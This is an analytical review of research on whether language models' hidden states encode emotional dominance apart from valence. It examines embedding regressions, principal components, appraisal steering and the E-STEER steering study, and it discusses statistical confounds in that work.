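Dominance follows valence so closely in human ratings that a direction tracking only valence would match dominance ratings fairly well. To show that a model represents dominance separately, researchers have to find the part of dominance that valence does not predict. Word embeddings seem to contain a little of it. Researchers have found several things in the hidden states of language models that resemble dominance, but they did not check them against human dominance ratings with valence held fixed.

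### Dominance in word embeddings

Plisiecki used regression on GloVe word embeddings to predict the ratings that Warriner and colleagues had collected. The regression weights gave a direction for each dimension. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal.

Valence accounts for much of the 0.67 correlation between predicted and rated dominance. If the embeddings contained nothing about dominance except what follows from valence, the predictions would still correlate with dominance ratings at about 0.73 × 0.717 = 0.52. The gap between 0.52 and 0.67 suggests that the embeddings also contain information about dominance that doesn't follow from valence. But Plisiecki compressed the embeddings to 18 components for valence and 54 for dominance. Using 54 components for valence might have improved the valence predictions, which would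 narrow the gap.

The valence and dominance directions also have similar words at their ends. "Wonderful", "superb" and "fabulous" are near the top of both. Dominance has "dedication" and "professionalism" at the high end and "cholera", "crippling" and "paranoia" at the low end. The low-end words describe things that are hard to control but also very unpleasant.

Plisiecki then found a direction for each of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions by predicting how many annotators had given a Reddit comment that label. Plisiecki removed what the emotions had in common and compared each direction with the valence, arousal and dominance directions. The emotions' valence and dominance coordinates correlated at 0.96, so valence accounts for 92 percent of the variation in dominance. The correlation is much higher than in the word ratings, probably in part because emotion words have fewer exceptions than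 ordinary vocabulary, which includes words for things like tools that people can control without finding them pleasant.

### What is left after removing valence

To isolate the remaining 8 percent, Plisiecki fitted a straight line:

predicted dominance = 0.91 × valence − 0.002

The residual is an emotion's actual dominance minus the dominance predicted from its valence. Anger has a valence of −0.45, so its predicted dominance is −0.41. Its actual dominance is −0.35, which leaves a residual of +0.06.

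| Emotion | Valence | Dominance | Residual dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | −0.51 | −0.37 | +0.10 |
| Anger | −0.45 | −0.35 | +0.06 |
| Disgust | −0.33 | −0.26 | +0.04 |
| Fear | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.04 |
| Nervousness | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.08 |

The order of anger and fear fits the theory that angry people feel more in control than frightened people. But the residuals of anger and fear are only 0.10 apart, while the 27 dominance coordinates run from −0.49 to 0.49. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.09, so neither emotion stands out.

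Several other emotions have larger residuals, and some are hard to explain as control. Caring has the highest, at +0.16. Excitement (−0.14) and love (−0.13) both have lower residuals than fear, but it is not obvious why excitement would involve so much less control than its pleasantness predicts. A straight line may fit the most pleasant emotions badly.

The order of the five emotions is also weak evidence by itself. If their residuals were in random order, the first three would all rank above the last two one time in ten. The emotion directions are noisy too: the model for nervousness, for example, correlated with the annotators' labels at only 0.20, and Plisiecki gives no margins of error for the residuals. However, the residuals have almost no correlation with the arousal coordinates (about −0.02), so they do not simply reflect arousal.

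Plisiecki concludes that dominance adds little independent information here but is not reducible to valence alone. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger effect or a second data set.

This evidence does not settle what language models represent. GloVe gives "control" the same vector in "she took control" and "she lost control", whereas a language model's hidden state for the word can depend on the rest of the sentence. Plisiecki chose fixed embeddings because their directions are easier to inspect, and acknowledges that contextual models may encode richer information. Hidden states could therefore contain much more residual dominance than GloVe.

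### A component named dominance

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) reported a dominance axis in hidden states. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and computed the principal components. Their main results are for Llama 3.1-8B and cover nine categories, including neutral.

| Component | Proposed name | Emotions at one end | Emotions at the other |
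|---|---|---|---|
| First | Valence | Happy, surprise, excitement | Anger, fear |
| Second | Dominance or perceived control | Happy, surprise | Fear, sadness |
| Third | Approach–avoidance | Excitement, happy, envy | Anger, fear |
| Fourth | Arousal or urgency | Surprise, fear | Happy, neutral |

Reichman and colleagues chose these names by looking at the order of the emotions along each component, not by comparing the components with human ratings. They are fairly cautious, writing that the second component "appears to reflect" dominance and that many components blend several emotional signals.

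The order of emotions on the second component was similar from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. Other models' orders correlated with Llama's at between 0.78 and 0.86. This is good evidence that the component is not an accident of one layer or model, but it doesn't establish that the component represents dominance, because something else could be just as stable.

The second component could be partly valence, since it has happiness at one end and fear and sadness at the other. The first component's name doesn't rule this out, because two uncorrelated components can both correlate with valence at up to 0.71 (the squares of their correlations can add up to 1). Surprise is also an odd example of being in control, since it usually follows something unexpected.

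Anger would be the most informative emotion here, but Reichman and colleagues do not mention it when they explain the second component. Dominance would be a much more convincing name if anger were close to happiness and far from fear. Reichman and colleagues' third component shows how flexible naming by inspection can be. They put anger with fear at the avoidance end, while Plisiecki, following a common view in psychology, associates anger with approach.

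### Hints in Claude's emotion vectors

The main text of the Anthropic study compares the principal components of Claude's emotion vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal, but not dominance. Frightened people usually feel less in control than joyful people, so the valence component, which runs from fear to joy, may well correlate with dominance too. Sofroniew and colleagues took their human ratings from a 1977 study that covered all three dimensions, so this correlation would be easy to check.

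Claude's vectors distinguish anger from fear. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, anger was grouped with hostility and frustration, while fear was close to anxiety. This difference need not be about control, because a model could separate the two emotions by the characters' actions alone. The stories covered the same topics for every emotion, but the angry characters smash mugs and tear up letters, while the frightened ones tremble and drop things.

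The effects of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant, give a more interesting hint. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the average projection on each emotion vector before and after this stage. The projection rose by 0.011 for "afraid" and 0.012 for "nervous", but by only 0.001 for "angry", and it fell for "disgusted" and "annoyed". Plisiecki's table splits the same five emotions in the same way. The projection also rose for "vulnerable" and fell for "self-confident" and "defiant".

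Valence can't easily explain this split, because all five emotions are unpleasant. A shift towards feeling less in control could explain it, but then "humiliated" and "embarrassed" should have risen, and both fell. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the change as a move from expressive to introspective emotions, which seems to fit the full list better.

Other studies of hidden states leave the question open. Van der Ben and colleagues took their human ratings from a lexicon that includes dominance, but reported correlations only for valence and arousal. Choi and Weber compared valence and arousal with two-dimensional maps, which have no third dimension for dominance. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built a three-dimensional emotion space from sparse autoencoder features. Each dimension correlated with both valence and arousal, so the third does not necessarily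 represent dominance.

### Control as a judgement about the situation

Some psychologists explain emotions by appraisals, a person's judgements about a situation, such as whether it is pleasant, who caused it and who can control it. This approach is close to Russell's view that dominance describes the circumstances of a feeling, and it suggests another way to look for dominance in a model.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of real events by people who also named the emotion they felt and rated their appraisals from 1 to 5. For example, the person who wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife" reported fear and gave ratings of 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency, meaning that someone else was responsible. The researchers ran their appraisal experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, which has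 16 layers. They trained a linear regression to predict each appraisal rating from the model's hidden states, and used its weights as the direction for that appraisal.

They also tried to change one appraisal without changing the others, using this formula:

z = v − Pv

Here v is the direction for one appraisal, and Pv is the part of v that a combination of the other appraisal directions can reproduce. Suppose the direction for control were (0.6, 0.8) and the only other direction, pleasantness, were (1, 0). Then Pv would be (0.6, 0), and subtracting it from v would leave z = (0, 0.8). Adding z to a hidden state would not change the state's projection on pleasantness.

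Tak and colleagues scaled z to a chosen strength, added it at layer 9, and recorded which of 13 labels the model then gave to each event.

| Change to the appraisals | Labels that became more common |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| More other-agency | Anger |
| Less other-agency | Guilt |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | Pride, with no joy |
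| Less pleasant, less other-agency | Guilt and fear, with no anger |
| Less pleasant, less predictable | Fear, compared with anger |

Guilt and anger are both unpleasant, so the results for other-agency are fairly strong evidence that the model represents more than valence, and that researchers can change some of the rest separately. However, the same changes gave implausible results in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

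Other-agency is how responsible someone else is for an event, which differs from how much control a person feels they have. A person in a flood may have no control even though nobody else is to blame, and a person arguing with a rude colleague may feel quite able to respond even though the colleague is entirely responsible. The people who described the events also rated how much control they, others and the situation had. However, Tak and colleagues report interventions only on pleasantness, other-agency and predictability, so we can't tell whether control can be changed separately from pleasantness.

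Their results also weaken the argument that dominance is needed to separate anger from fear. In this model, changing who was responsible or how predictable the event was could also move the labels between anger and fear. A model might therefore distinguish the two without representing control.

Tak and colleagues measured the outcome by counting emotion labels and did not ask people to rate the pleasantness of any new text, so they could have missed a small change in valence. They used only events that the model had already labelled correctly, and they caution that appraisals may correlate with emotions without causing them.

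### The missing test

None of these studies tests whether hidden states predict human dominance ratings better than valence alone does. To test this directly, researchers could predict dominance from valence and arousal ratings, allowing for nonlinear relationships, then add the hidden states as predictors and check whether predictions improve on held-out words or texts.

In the ratings of Warriner and colleagues, valence explains 51 percent of the variation in dominance. If adding a model's hidden states as predictors raised this to 65 percent, and arousal did not account for the gain, the extra 14 points would be evidence that the model represents some dominance information beyond valence. Because the dominance ratings contain error, with a reliability of 0.770, even a model that represented dominance perfectly could explain only about 77 percent of the variation.

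The dominance direction should also work for emotions the researchers did not use to find it. For example, they could find it by comparing anger with fear, then test whether it separates pride from awe, two pleasant emotions that differ in control. A direction that only detected angry behaviour would probably fail this test.

Pairs of stories could help to separate control from responsibility and surprise. For example, a stranger could suddenly shout at either a guard who can have him removed or a prisoner who cannot leave. The stranger is responsible in both versions and the event is equally unexpected, but the guard has more control. The guard's situation is probably also less unpleasant, so researchers would need to have people rate the stories and then choose pairs with similar valence.

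Researchers would also need to decide whether they are testing power or a feeling of control, since the prisoner in the story feels powerless while the stranger seems powerful.

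## Steering a model along all three dimensions: the E-STEER study

E-STEER is a method for steering a language model along valence, arousal and dominance while it works. Sun, Li and colleagues developed it to test whether emotion changes how well a model performs, and used it on reasoning problems, story writing, safety and multi-step tasks. Performance mostly followed an inverted U, peaking at a moderate level of each dimension and falling towards both extremes. The researchers describe this as consistent with psychological theories of human emotion. The drop at the extremes could also have a simpler explanation, because a large enough push in almost any direction damages a model's output.

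### How E-STEER builds a push

The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Sun, Li and colleagues attached a sparse autoencoder to layer 17, about halfway through the model. The autoencoder turns each hidden state h into a list of feature values z, and its decoder D turns z back into a hidden state.

The researchers found a set of features for each dimension. They gave the model pairs of prompts that contrast on that dimension, took the 50 features that best separated the two sides, and kept only the stable ones.

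Equations 5 to 7 of the paper turn these sets into a change to the hidden state. In simplified notation, the first two apply to one dimension at a time, and the third combines all three:

(5) v = D(z + s·m) − D(z)

(6) r = c · sign(s) · v

(7) h′ = h + r(valence) + r(arousal) + r(dominance)

Here m is a list with 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest. The offset s is positive to raise the dimension and negative to lower it. Equation 5 adds s to the selected features, decodes the new list, and subtracts the decoder's output for the original list. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. Equation 6 rescales this direction by c, a positive number that stands for all the scaling, and equation 7 adds the three rescaled directions to the original hidden state.

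Sun, Li and colleagues do not report the value of α, the strength setting in the scaling, so readers can't tell how large a push of 3 or 6 is compared with the hidden state. Sofroniew and colleagues state strength relative to the average length of a hidden state. In their preference test it was 0.5, so each push was half as long as the average hidden state.

#### A sign that cancels

Equation 6 has a more puzzling problem. The decoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant. If w is the sum of the selected features' directions, equation 5 gives v = s·w, which already contains the sign of s. Equation 6 then multiplies by the sign again:

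r = c · sign(s) · s · w = c · |s| · w

Suppose w is (1, 0) and c is 1. An offset of 3 gives v = (3, 0) and r = (3, 0). An offset of −3 gives v = (−3, 0), and multiplying by −1 gives (3, 0) again. A push towards unpleasantness would therefore be the same as a push towards pleasantness.

The results show that the signs did not cancel. If they had, every result at −3would match the one at 3. Instead, positive and negative settings had different effects on nearly every task, and the valence of the generated stories rose almost in a straight line with the requested valence. The code Sun, Li and colleagues ran probably uses the sign only once, and the printed equation repeats it by mistake. Someone could confirm this by checking the code, and could find the missing α there too.

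### Reasoning and writing

The researchers tested reasoning on LogiQA 2.0 (logic puzzles), HumanEval (programming problems) and Math (mathematics problems). They measured how often the model gave a readable answer within the length limit and how often it solved the task.

The model gave 33.1 percent more readable answers with positive valence than with negative valence. The number of readable answers followed a U-shaped curve for both arousal and dominance, with the lowest points at an arousal of −3 and a dominance of 3. Sun, Li and colleagues think that strong activation makes the model stop reasoning early, so it finishes in time but may not give the right answer.

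Task success followed an inverted U on all three dimensions. The best arousal setting was 3, which improved on neutral by 4.7 percent. The best valence setting was positive but closer to neutral on harder tasks, with an average gain of 3.4 percent. The best dominance setting was −6 on easier tasks and 3 on harder ones such as mathematics, and the gain over neutral reached 14.5 percent.

These percentages are relative, so the changes are smaller than they may look. In one check on logic puzzles, success rose from 57.5 percent at neutral valence to 60.7 percent at valences of 3 and 6. The researchers call this gain of 3.2 percentage points a 5.6 percent improvement, because 3.2 is 5.6 percent of 57.5. With 500 puzzles, each rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

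Repeated tests make some of the findings more convincing. Sun, Li and colleagues found that success on other datasets was on average 10.0 percent higher at positive valence than at negative. When they tested a different model, gpt-oss-20B, with an autoencoder at layer 11, its success on logic puzzles rose from 54.5 percent at neutral valence to 57.1 percent at a valence of 3. Positive valence therefore seems fairly likely to help slightly on logic puzzles, whatever the reason.

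The psychological explanations are less convincing. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that low dominance makes the model check its work repeatedly, which helps with easy tasks but introduces errors in hard ones. But if low dominance had helped with hard tasks instead, repeated checking would have explained that too, perhaps more naturally.

The E-STEER paper also cites a 1908 study in which the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice with electric shocks. The mice learned a difficult task fastest with moderate shocks and an easy one fastest with stronger shocks. Later psychologists took this to mean that moderate arousal is best and that the best level falls as tasks get harder. E-STEER's results match the first claim but not the second, because higher arousal helped at every level of difficulty. The best levels of valence and dominance did change with difficulty, but the mouse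 experiments did not address those dimensions.

For writing, the model continued short children's stories from a collection called TinyStories, and a language model graded the results. Relevance, coherence and creativity all peaked at moderate settings and fell toward the extremes. Mild calmness (arousal −3) improved on neutral by 5.2 percent, mild confidence (dominance 3) by 33.6 percent and mild positivity (valence 3) by 6.5 percent. Stories were 23.3 percent more concise under negative valence than under positive. The gain from confidence is much larger than the others, but it depends on the grader, which may simply give assured prose higher scores.

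In the safety tests, moderately lower valence and arousal and higher dominance reduced the share of harmful, biased or false outputs.

### A three-part agent

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Sun, Li and colleagues built one with a planner that writes a plan, a decider that checks it and later chooses between candidate answers, and an executor that does the work with tools or further analysis. The executor also reports a confidence level for each result. The tasks came from three collections, including HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and GAIA, a test for general assistants.

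| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best level for workable plans | −3 | −3 | Positive |
| Best level for choosing the most confident answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best level for overall success | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain in overall success over neutral | 16.0% | 16.7% | 28.0% |
| Range of overall success | 145.2% | 57.6% | 145.5% |

Dominance had the largest effect on overall success, and part of that effect seems to have come from the planner, which produced 79.8 percent more workable plans under positive dominance than under negative dominance. The executor changed least, which the researchers attribute to its work being mostly objective tool use.

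The best level for a single step was not always the best for the whole agent. An arousal of −3 was best for planning, though only 0.3 percent better than neutral, while an arousal of 3 was best for the agent as a whole. A valence of −3 was best for both plans and overall success, but 3 was best for choosing answers. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute these mismatches to interactions between the steps. That is reasonable, but it means the results for individual steps do little to explain the overall gains.

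Some of the measures for the individual parts also depend on the executor's confidence. The researchers scored a revised plan as an improvement if the executor was more confident in it, and scored the decider as rational if it picked the answer with the highest confidence. Steering a model towards dominance might raise its stated confidence without improving its work. Overall success is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

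The ranges in the last row suggest that the worst steering settings reduced success below neutral, if each range is a percentage of the lowest score. They can't be percentages of neutral success, because the best dominance setting reached 128 percent of neutral and the worst would then fall below zero. If they are percentages of the lowest score, the best dominance setting scored 2.455 times as high as the worst, which puts the worst at 128 / 2.455, or about 52 percent of neutral. The same calculation puts the worst valence setting at about 47 percent of neutral and the worst arousal setting at about 74 percent. Dominance steering would then have raised success by 28 percent at its best setting and lowered it by 48 percent at its worst.

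### Whether the text has the intended emotion

Sun, Li and colleagues checked that E-STEER changes the emotion in the model's writing. They had the model continue stories at different requested levels of valence, arousal and dominance, and scored the results with a regressor trained on EmoBank that also used word ratings from Mohammad's lexicon. They then repeated the test with ordinary prompts instead of steering.

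| Correlation | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and scored level, E-STEER | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Requested and scored level, prompting | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Regressor and human ratings, EmoBank | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Steering did better than prompting on every dimension, and the advantage was largest for dominance. The correlations in the first row are surprisingly high, given that the regressor's scores for arousal and dominance match human ratings only moderately well. They were probably calculated from the average score at each level, which removes most of the random error.

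The regressor scores every story on all three dimensions, so the researchers could have reported nine correlations, one for each pairing of a requested dimension with a scored one. They reported only the three in which the dimensions match. The other six would show leakage, such as a rise in valence when the push is meant for dominance. Without them, the 0.92 correlation for dominance is ambiguous, because human ratings of valence and dominance are correlated and a regressor trained on such ratings may score pleasant text as dominant. If the dominance push made the stories more pleasant, that alone could raise their dominance scores.

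Sun and colleagues, the separate team that fitted valence and arousal axes to emotion vectors, did measure whether steering one dimension also changed the other. They steered Llama 3.1-8B while it answered 130 neutral prompts, and scored the replies from 1 to 5 with a similar regressor. The strongest push towards pleasantness raised valence by 0.75 and arousal by 0.49. The strongest push towards unpleasantness lowered valence by 0.73 and raised arousal by 0.22. Pushing along arousal hardly changed valence.

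This matches the V shape in human word ratings and shows that leakage can occur even when the two directions are exactly at right angles, as theirs were. E-STEER's valence steering may well raise arousal in the same way, in which case some of its effect on reasoning could come from arousal.

### What the random features show

To test whether E-STEER works through emotional features, Sun, Li and colleagues replaced the selected features with random ones and repeated the logic puzzles. The variation in success across settings fell by 70.9 percent on average. For valence, it fell from 34.1 percent to 3.4 percent. When they replaced half of the features, the variation for valence was 6.6 percent, excluding one setting where success dropped sharply, which they considered an isolated deviation.

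The result for valence is strong evidence that the choice of features matters, but the evidence looks weaker for arousal and dominance. If 70.9 percent is a simple average over the three dimensions, and variation fell by 90.0 percent for valence, then it fell by only about 61 percent on average for the other two, and random features would still have produced nearly two-fifths of their original variation.

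The test does not show whether the three sets are distinct. If the valence and dominance sets contained exactly the same features, replacing them with random ones would still flatten both curves, and the validation would come out just as well. The number of features the sets share would be useful here, but the validation does not include it.

The features found for valence and dominance are likely to overlap somewhat if the prompts were not balanced. A prompt that expresses confidence is usually also more pleasant than one that expresses helplessness, so features for pleasantness could rank high in both searches. Plisiecki found a near-perfect correlation between valence and dominance, which suggests that it may be hard to write emotional prompts that differ on only one of them.

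Suppose the valence and dominance sets each have 20 features and share 10 of them, and all the features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The directions for valence and dominance then have a cosine of 10/20, or 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart, and a push of 6 units along dominance is also a push of 3 units along valence. Using sets with no features in common would reduce this problem but might not remove it, because the directions of different features need not be at right angles.

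The results show that the valence and dominance sets can't be nearly identical. If they were, performance would peak on the same side of zero for both dimensions. Instead, the agent did best at a valence of −3 but a dominance of 3, and easier reasoning tasks went better with positive valence but negative dominance. The sets could still partly overlap, which could make the effect of either dimension look larger or smaller than it is.

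### A best level of emotion, or too large a push

An inverted U could mean that a model has a best level of emotion, but it would also appear if steering disturbed the model's calculations more as it got stronger.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the mathematics of this for a simplified language model. They measured performance by cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. For a small steering strength α, they proved that cross-entropy rises by approximately

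½ · V · α²

where V measures how unevenly the push changes the odds of the likely next tokens. V can't be negative and α is squared, so small pushes in opposite directions do equal harm, and doubling a push makes the harm four times as large. The proof assumes that the model already predicts its training text as well as possible, so any change can only make it worse.

Real models behaved in the same way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models with directions for concepts such as joy, depression and mathematics. Each time, cross-entropy formed a U around zero steering strength. It levelled off at very large strengths because the output no longer depended on the prompt. Since higher cross-entropy means worse prediction, the U corresponds to an inverted U in performance. This pattern appeared for both emotional and non-emotional concepts.

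In E-STEER, gpt-oss-20B also tended to produce unstable output at the extreme valence and dominance settings of 9 and −9. Sun and colleagues saw something similar with Llama. At their strongest setting, between 84 and 94 percent of replies under negative valence were no longer normal text.

However, disturbance alone would put the peak at neutral, and E-STEER's peaks are mostly at 3 or −3. Chance could explain some of this. There appear to be seven settings, from −9 to 9 in steps of three. If emotion had no effect and the settings differed only by random error, neutral would come first just one time in seven, and another setting would usually seem to beat it. This could explain gains of a few percent, but hardly the larger ones for the agent, unless there were very few tasks.

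A steady benefit from one direction could also move the peak. This would happen if each unit of dominance added 1.2 points to a model's score and the disturbance subtracted 0.2 times the square of the push.

| Push | Steady benefit | Disturbance | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −7.2 | −7.2 | −14.4 |
| −3 | −3.6 | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 0 |

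The total follows an inverted U that peaks at 3. In this example, more dominance always helps, and the total falls after 3 only because of the size of the push. A researcher who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that moderate confidence is best and that too much makes the model careless.

Other steering experiments have produced inverted U curves without relying on any theory of emotion. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate and being deceptive. As they increased the steering strength, the intended behaviour generally became more common and then less common, while the coherence of the replies fell throughout. A few formatting habits kept improving instead.

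*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a closer parallel, because it measured correct answers. Its method steers a small Llama model according to the model's uncertainty. As the steering strength increased, accuracy on commonsense questions and school mathematics rose above the unsteered level, then began to fall at the highest setting. Moderate steering can therefore improve reasoning, and stronger steering can undo some of the improvement, even when the steering does not target emotion.

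Sun and colleagues' results for mathematics look more like pure disturbance. They steered Llama along arousal and tested it on 500 problems. It solved 39.2 percent without steering, 38.8 percent with a small push down and 38.4 percent with a small push up. With pushes twice as large, it solved 38.6 percent (down) and 37.8 percent (up). Every push lowered the score, whereas E-STEER found a gain of 4.7 percent from raised arousal. The differences are tiny (0.4 points is two problems) and the models differ, so this is only slight evidence against E-STEER's finding.

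#### Whether size alone is enough

The best evidence against the disturbance explanation is that random features had much less effect than the selected ones. If E-STEER's rescaling made both pushes equally long, their length alone can't explain the curves. Sun and colleagues similarly found that random directions left the model's rate of refusing requests almost unchanged, while the arousal direction changed it greatly.

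*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a test of 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match the activity of real autoencoder features. Depending on the layer, 69 to 85 percent of the random directions had no distinct effect on the model's replies, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the real features.

But models may be more sensitive to any meaningful direction than to a random one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by turning hidden states towards different directions without changing their length, then measuring how much the activations in a later layer changed. In Gemma-2-9B, turning them towards a wealth or gender direction had more effect than turning them equally far towards a random one. In six models, pure concept directions also had more effect than mixtures of two concepts.

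This weakens E-STEER's random control. A sum of many unrelated features has no particular meaning and may have little effect on the later layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mixed only two directions at a time and mostly steered at a very early layer, so their result may not hold at layer 17. Still, a set of features for wealth or gender might have disrupted performance on the logic puzzles as much as the emotional features did. The random control shows that the selected features have an unusually large effect, but not that the effect comes from emotion, let alone from one dimension of it.

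The different shapes of the curves are harder to explain by a general disturbance. That would not make the agent do best at negative valence and positive dominance, or make its answers more readable at one end of the valence scale than at the other. The directions probably have some specific effects, with general damage added at the extremes. This would explain why the curves fall at the ends, but not why they rise in the middle.

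### Independent in the introduction, entangled in the conclusion

E-STEER's design relies on valence, arousal and dominance being independent, as Sun, Li and colleagues claim in their introduction. They search for each dimension's features separately, add the three directions as if none affected the others, and attribute each change in performance to the dimension they meant to steer.

Sun, Li and colleagues rightly concede at the end that the dimensions are hard to disentangle, but the concession comes after the results it should qualify. They still report the agent's 28.0 percent gain as an effect of dominance, without estimating how much of it might be due to valence or arousal. They also attribute the difficulty to an inherent limitation of describing emotion by these three dimensions. That is partly right, since people's ratings on the dimensions are correlated too. How much the dimensions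 mix in E-STEER is a separate question, and the researchers could have measured it by counting shared features, calculating the angles between their three directions, and reporting the six missing correlations from their own regressor.

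## Why the effect of one dimension is hard to isolate

Calling valence, arousal and dominance independent can mean that people's ratings on them are uncorrelated across a set of words or texts, that their directions in a model's hidden states are at right angles, or that steering along one leaves the others unchanged in the text the model writes. A study such as E-STEER can credit a change in performance to a single dimension only if the dimensions are independent in the third sense. Uncorrelated ratings and right angles don't establish that.

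### One example for all three claims

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The valence direction is (1, 0) and the dominance direction is (0.70, 0.71). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.7. Moving the hidden state by 1 along the valence direction therefore raises its valence projection by 1 and its dominance projection by 0.7.

A researcher now collects one text for each combination of pleasant or unpleasant with in control or powerless.

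| Text about | Valence projection | Dominance projection | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | 1 | 1 | (1, 0.42) |
| Awe | 1 | −1 | (1, −2.38) |
| Anger | −1 | 1 | (−1, 2.38) |
| Fear | −1 | −1 | (−1, −0.42) |

Valence and dominance are uncorrelated in these four texts, but their directions are far from perpendicular, so steering the text about awe by 1 along valence also raises its dominance projection from −1 to −0.3.

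The reverse can also happen. In the earlier collection of ten texts, valence and arousal correlated at 0.6 even though their directions were at right angles.

Neither property determines how steering changes the output. Suppose the researcher found the "dominance" direction (0.70, 0.71) by comparing confident texts with helpless ones, and the confident texts were also more pleasant. The later layers might use only the second number to decide how much in control a character sounds. Steering along valence would then raise the measured dominance projection by 0.7 without making the character sound more in control. Steering along "dominance" would make the text more pleasant as well as more confident.

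Steering along perpendicular directions can also fail to give separate effects. If later layers make strongly pleasant or unpleasant text livelier, steering valence in either direction will raise arousal in the output, even if the arousal projection doesn't change at the layer where the researcher steers. A model whose dimensions can be steered separately could still produce text with correlated valence and dominance ratings, since most of the stories people ask for may be about pride and fear.

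### Correlation also depends on the spread of the texts

With the directions kept at a cosine of 0.7, the correlation between the projections depends on how the hidden states are spread out. If the two numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have standard deviations a and b, the correlation is

r = 0.7a / √(0.49a² + 0.51b²)

| Spread of the first number (a) | Spread of the second number (b) | Correlation |
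|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 |

The correlation equals the cosine only when the spread is the same in every direction. With the same model, texts that differ mainly in pleasantness, such as restaurant reviews, would give a high correlation, while texts chosen to be about equally pleasant would give a low one.

The correlations between dimensions in human ratings also vary between studies. *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* compares several sets of norms, in which the correlation between valence and dominance ranges from 0.27 for Dutch words to 0.839 for the ANEW list, with Polish words at 0.64. The correlation between arousal and dominance ranges from −0.18 to 0.59. The Polish researchers suggest that Dutch participants may understand the words differently for cultural reasons. Different instructions to the raters could also be responsible,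 as they probably were for Mohammad's lexicon. In either case, a correlation describes one set of items and raters, so researchers can't treat it as a fixed fact about the two dimensions.

### What correlation does to a regression

Correlation between the dimensions causes a separate problem when researchers measure texts instead of steering the model. Suppose they score many of a model's answers for valence and dominance, record whether each answer was correct, and use regression to estimate how much each dimension contributes to correctness. If the two scores usually rise and fall together, few answers show what happens when one changes without the other.

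The variance inflation factor measures the resulting loss of precision. For two predictors with correlation r, it is

1 / (1 − r²)

The variance inflation factor is the variance of an estimated effect divided by what that variance would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. Its square root is the factor by which the margin of error widens.

| Source of the correlation | r | Increase in variance | Increase in margin of error |
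|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch word norms | 0.27 | 1.08 times | 1.04 times |
| Invented example | 0.70 | 1.96 times | 1.40 times |
| ANEW | 0.839 | 3.38 times | 1.84 times |
| Plisiecki's emotion directions | 0.96 | 12.8 times | 3.57 times |

If the correlation between the predictors is 0.7, researchers need about twice as many answers to get the same precision as with uncorrelated predictors, and at 0.96 they need almost 13 times as many. Suppose dominance raises the score by 3 points, with a standard error of 1 point when the predictors are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.7 raises the standard error to 1.4 points, which leaves the effect just detectable, but a correlation of 0.96 raises it to 3.6 points, and the effect would look like chance.

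When valence and dominance are correlated, including both in a regression makes the estimates of their effects less precise, but they are still right on average. Leaving valence out is worse because it biases the estimate for dominance. If one standard deviation of valence adds 10 points, dominance adds nothing, and their correlation is 0.7, a regression on dominance alone will show an effect of 7 points per standard deviation of dominance. More data will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

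Including both dimensions in the regression does not fully solve this if the scorer is noisier for one of them. Suppose success depends entirely on dominance, but half of the variation in the dominance scores is random error, while the valence scores have none. If true valence and true dominance correlate at 0.7, the regression gives valence a weight of 0.46 and dominance 0.48, so it attributes almost half of dominance's effect to valence. The usual scorers measure valence much better than dominance, so regressions that use them seem likely to make this mistake.

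It may also be impossible to divide the explained variation between two correlated dimensions. Hamilton (1987), in *The American Statistician*, pointed out that a predictor explains the same amount alone as it adds after another predictor if and only if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose valence and dominance each correlate at 0.5 with success, and at 0.7 with each other. Either one alone explains 25 percent of the variation in success, but together they explain only 29 percent. Whichever enters the regression first accounts for 25 percentage points and the other adds 4, and the data give no basis for choosing the order.

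Steering avoids part of this problem because the researchers choose how far to push along each direction. They can test every combination of high and low valence with high and low dominance, so that the settings are uncorrelated. But if the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a push along dominance also moves the activations 0.7 times as far along valence. A balanced design therefore makes the effect of each push easier to estimate, but it doesn't show which dimension caused the effect.

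### What a right angle guarantees

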